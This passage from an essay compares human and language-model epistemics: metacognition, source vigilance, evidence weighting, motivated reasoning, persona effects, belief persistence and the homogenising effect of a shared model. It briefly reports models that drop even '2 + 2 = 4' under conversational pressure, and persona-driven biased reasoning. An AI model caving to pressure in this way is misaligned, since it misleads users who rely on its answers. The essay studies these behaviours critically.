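Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison, which sets a person who has instruments, colleagues and institutions against a model without its search tools, developers or users. On their own, people often mistake correlation for cause and misjudge their confidence, and they depend on written records, replication and review to catch the errors. A telescope doesn't perceive anything either, but astronomers learn from it because they check what it shows. This answers the comparison well, but it relies on the people around the model to do the checking, so it doesn't show that the model itself weighs evidence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, demand that critics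 who call models "just" text predictors specify which capacity models lack and provide evidence that they lack it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make one claim specific enough to test, which is that models lack metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and so can't recognize that they don't know something. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and measured its confidence in each answer. They then repeated the questions and allowed it to decline. It declined 57 per cent of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty did. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it cut the share of questions the model declined to 7 per cent, and lowering it increased the share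 to 66.5 per cent.

So these models have a signal of uncertainty that affects what they do, but GPT-4o didn't use it well. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7 per cent on all the questions to 69.1 per cent on those it chose to answer. Judging by its first answers, it would have got about 60 per cent of the declined questions right.

Perception gives people less of an advantage over models on contested facts than on everyday ones. A restaurant owner can see their own staff, but not the effect of a minimum wage rise on a whole state. An economist who studies this mostly analyses figures that other people collected, and a model with the right tools can do the same. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that such tools make a model "more convincing rather than more knowing". That may be true of a model that only retrieves passages that sound right, but it is less plausible for one that runs a calculation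 on employment data, because the result can contradict what the model would otherwise have written.

#### Core beliefs

Perception and action may matter more for core beliefs, the ones that most of a person's other beliefs depend on, such as the belief that objects don't vanish when nobody is looking. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein compared them to the hinges on which a door turns. Someone who loses an argument about whether the external world exists still gets up and leaves the room, and everything that happens next fits the belief that it exists. By contrast, Sokol and colleagues got models to drop or suspend even the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 under pressure in conversation.

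Holding some beliefs this firmly is reasonable if the evidence for them is overwhelming. But people can mistakenly hold a contested claim just as firmly. For a committed trade unionist or free-marketeer, a view about the minimum wage may support so many other opinions that giving it up feels impossible. A claim isn't more likely to be true because other opinions depend on it, so neither a person nor a model should treat a contested claim as a core belief for that reason.

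### Judging sources and remembering them

Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental abilities, which they call epistemic vigilance, that protect them from being misled. Listeners assess whether a speaker is competent and means well, and they compare the message with what they already believe. Even young children prefer to learn from people who have been right before. On this account, people can trust each other most of the time because they stay alert to signs that they shouldn't.

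People's vigilance doesn't necessarily work well on websites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had 50 Italian adults and a system of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents judge news outlets by the same procedure. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and called the outlet reliable or unreliable. The researchers compared the verdicts on 27 outlets with NewsGuard's ratings.

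The people's verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable outlet but were too strict, rejecting 77 per cent of the outlets that people had judged reliable. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, people gave more importance to emotive language and professional writing, while the agents put ownership transparency among their top three criteria.

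Loru and colleagues conclude that models replace judgement with plausible-sounding associations. Part of their evidence comes from a larger test of six models on 2,286 English-language outlets. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 out of 1 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, so it relied heavily on what it already associated with the outlet's name. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

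The comparison with people is weaker evidence for the conclusion. People gave more weight to style than the agents did, though style is a poor sign of truth, and their verdicts were worse by the study's own standard. Relying on an outlet's reputation isn't a mistake in itself, since people do it too. Ownership transparency is one of NewsGuard's criteria, so the agents may have learned from published ratings what a good answer looks like. The rankings also show only the reasons each group stated, which may not be what produced its verdicts.

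#### Forgetting who said it

In the 1951 study that compared Oppenheimer with *Pravda*, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss also tested what happens as people forget a source. They gave students identical articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. Immediately afterwards, the trusted sources had changed over three times as many opinions. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared. In a 1953 follow-up, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some people who the speaker had been, and the difference returned. Later researchers found that distrusted sources gain influence over time only under certain conditions, but people commonly remember a claim and forget where it came from.

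A language model after pretraining is in a similar position to a person who remembers a claim but has forgotten its source. Kelman and Hovland's participants took a speaker's credibility into account again when they were reminded who had spoken, and search results that name their sources can help a model do the same. Until they know the source, neither a person nor a model should be more confident in a claim than its likely sources justify. Someone who half-remembers a statistic about job losses, for example, shouldn't assume that it came from a good study.

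#### Counting and weighing evidence

People also neglect shared sources. In an experiment by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019), participants earned money for accurately estimating an unknown number. Four computers had each produced an independent estimate. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, but saw each of the other three only as an average with A's.

Suppose A's estimate is 400 and the other three are all 200. Participants see 400, 300, 300 and 300. The average of these is 325, which gives A's estimate 62.5 per cent of the weight when it should have 25 per cent. Someone who works out the original estimates and averages them gets 250.

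Many participants averaged what they saw, while others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the original estimates greatly reduced the mistake. So people, like some models, can often handle dependence between sources but don't do so unprompted. When Shao and colleagues stated the dependence exactly, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were nearly perfect. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show that these models are better than people at noticing dependence in real sources.

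Even with independent evidence, people's confidence tends to follow how one-sided the evidence is more than how much of it there is. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) told students that a coin favoured one side, which came up three times in five, and asked how confident they were that it favoured heads after various results. By Bayes' rule, if both biases are equally likely at the start, the odds that it favours heads are

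(0.6/0.4)^(heads − tails).

Only the difference between heads and tails matters. The students paid more attention to the proportion of heads.

| Result | Correct probability that the coin favours heads | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 19 heads, 14 tails | 0.88 | 0.60 |

People were overconfident when a small sample was one-sided and underconfident when a large sample was mixed. Similarly, a reader may give too much weight to three studies that all find job losses and too little to thirty studies in which a modest majority find them. Li and colleagues found that models also misjudge the amount of evidence, though in less predictable directions.

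### Motives

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that serves a conclusion the person already wants to reach. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied it in two experiments with 126 and 136 American students. Participants gave their views on gun control or affirmative action, then chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, each labeled with the organization it came from. Later they rated four arguments for and four against the other policy. The researchers repeatedly told them to be even-handed.

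The effects were strongest among the third of participants who knew most about politics. They chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time and rated those arguments as stronger. Informed participants and those with strong views also spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on opposing arguments, and participants mostly criticized such arguments in their comments. After the best-informed third read the balanced set on affirmative action, their views became on average 27 per cent more extreme. The least informed showed little or no bias in their ratings.

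Dan Kahan and colleagues found a similar pattern with numbers. They showed 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it improved and 21 got worse. The raw counts make the cream look effective, but 75 per cent of users improved, compared with 84 per cent of non-users. In another version, the same figures described crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose politics matched the correct answer about the ban were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics matched the wrong one. Among people who were worse with numbers, the gap was 25 points.

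Prior beliefs can justify doubting a surprising study, but Kahan's participants only had to say what the table showed. Kahan also points out, in a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, that people's positions on unrelated facts tend to cluster. Evidence about the death penalty has no bearing on whether a vaccine is safe, so evidence alone doesn't explain why people's views on one tend to predict their views on the other.

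#### Evidence that people do update

Corrections usually move people's beliefs towards the facts, which would not happen if people only defended their side. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no issue on which they strengthened the false belief. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a statistically significant movement towards the facts on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported a backfire effect in 2010, when conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. An earlier stage of Wood and Porter's research, which Poynter (2016) reported, also found backfire on Iraq's weapons, but on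 none of the other 35 issues tested.

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues more broadly that people on opposite sides usually move in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they receive the same information. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax and others read nothing. Democrats and Republicans began more than a point apart on a seven-point scale, and the article moved both groups between half a point and a full point towards the flat tax. Guess and Coppock also found no backlash in experiments on gun control, the death penalty and the minimum wage.

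Loyalty to a party leader doesn't seem to stop people from being persuaded by arguments. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 48 messages on 24 issues. People responded to the arguments just as much when their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

These findings are compatible with much of the evidence for motivated reasoning. Coppock randomly assigned people to receive information, whereas Taber and Lodge let them choose much of it and had no comparison group that read nothing. People may respond similarly to the same article but rarely choose the same ones. They can also dislike an argument and the person making it but still move a little towards its conclusion. But the stronger prediction, that opposing evidence regularly makes people disagree more strongly,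 now looks wrong.

Parallel movement is also roughly what Bayes' rule predicts. Two readers who start far apart but give a study the same weight should both move towards its finding, though they may still disagree afterwards. The comparison is loose because most of these experiments measured support for policies, which depends on values as well as facts.

#### Giving a model an identity

A model has no job or friendships to protect. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models and found that models without an assigned identity did not reproduce the human pattern.

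Assigning a model an identity in the prompt can change this. Dash and colleagues (2025) gave eight models personas by instructing them to answer as a particular kind of person, then tested them on tasks that included Kahan's gun control problem. Models with a political persona were up to 90 per cent more likely to interpret the results correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that personas can impair reasoning even where politics is irrelevant. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33 per cent lower on average when told to answer as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one.

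A model with a persona may be imitating how it expects such a person to answer, without wanting any conclusion to be true. The same uncertainty affects research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to bring their attitudes into line with what they have done. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him to match the essay, especially when it had seemingly been free to choose which one to write. Critics call this a context window effect, because the essay was still in the model's input when it gave its rating. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) maintain that the pattern mimics human dissonance but don't claim that the model is sentient.

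The effect on a user is much the same whichever explanation is right. Someone who has asked a model for a speech against the minimum wage is better off asking for the evidence in a new conversation. The norm is also the same for people and models, since neither wanting a conclusion nor playing a character who wants it is evidence for it. Motives do affect how far others should trust a speaker, which is a reason to ask about a person's interests, or about a model's instructions and what its training rewarded.

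### What lasts after a conversation

When people revise a belief, the change often fades, but it can last. Coppock estimates that one third to one half of the effect of a persuasive message remains after ten days. Longer exchanges may have more durable effects. Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The discussions reduced their belief by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction remained two months later.

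Corrections don't always remove the original belief. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a cupboard containing paint and gas cylinders, and later read that the cupboard had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire.

When a model revises a belief, the change usually lasts only until the conversation ends. If an economist convinces it that a study is flawed, the next user gets the old answer, and the economist may have to make the same argument again in their next conversation. The advantage is that someone who talks a model into a falsehood hasn't changed what it tells anyone else.

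A model or its developer has to decide both what to conclude in the current conversation and what to keep for later ones, two decisions that people rarely separate. When it answers, the model should follow the evidence it has. Saving the conclusion needs more care, because the model may later read it without the argument that supported it. A useful note would record who provided the evidence, how much there was and what it was about. "The user says that two local restaurants cut staff" is safer to store than "the minimum wage costs jobs". If developers plan to train the conclusion into the weights, they should check the evidence independently, since the change will reach every user.

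### One model and many minds

A shared model's error doesn't cancel out as separate people's errors can, but the model may also make each person more accurate. Whether the group gains or loses depends on two quantities, which a simple identity relates:

(error of the group's average)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each person's distance from the group's average)².

The last term measures how much the estimates vary. A shared model makes the group's average estimate more accurate only if it reduces individual errors by more than it reduces this variation.

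Suppose a minimum wage rise eliminates 100,000 jobs, and four people estimate the loss at 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 200,000. Their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 60,000 jobs, but the average of their estimates is 110,000, which is off by only 10,000. If they all adopt a model's estimate of 130,000, the typical individual error halves to 30,000, but the error of the group's average triples to 30,000.

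If the four people had instead shared a mistake that made each estimate 100,000 higher, their average would have been wrong by 110,000 and the model would have helped them greatly. People who follow the same partisan media probably share mistakes. On settled questions such as the cause of global warming, a loss of variety is welcome if it comes from people giving up false beliefs.

Experiments on people suggest that this loss is a real risk. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see each other's estimates. The estimates became more alike, but the group didn't become more accurate. Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) found that seeing others' estimates made the average more accurate in groups where everyone had equal influence. In groups where everyone saw the estimates of one central person, the average moved towards that person's view,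 and its accuracy depended on whether that view was good.

A widely used model resembles the central person, although its answers vary between conversations and languages. Random variation doesn't remove a bias that all its answers share, and consulting several models helps less than it might because their errors are correlated. These experiments didn't involve language models or contested facts, so they don't show how large the effect would be. Researchers could find out by randomly giving people access to one model, several models or none, and measuring the accuracy and variety of their estimates. They could use economic forecasts, since the outcomes eventually become known.

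A group can also lose its understanding of why a claim is true. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) distinguishes between getting a claim from a reliable source and understanding the reasons for it. A model can supply reliable claims, but if people stop learning the reasons, fewer of them will be able to notice when a claim is wrong. Hila's argument is theoretical, and people already accept most scientific claims without knowing the reasons. But the worry is stronger when people would also use the model to check its answer.

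The number of people who ask doesn't affect the evidence, so it should change only how carefully the model explains its credence, not the credence itself. Users can help keep estimates varied by writing down their own estimates before they ask the model.
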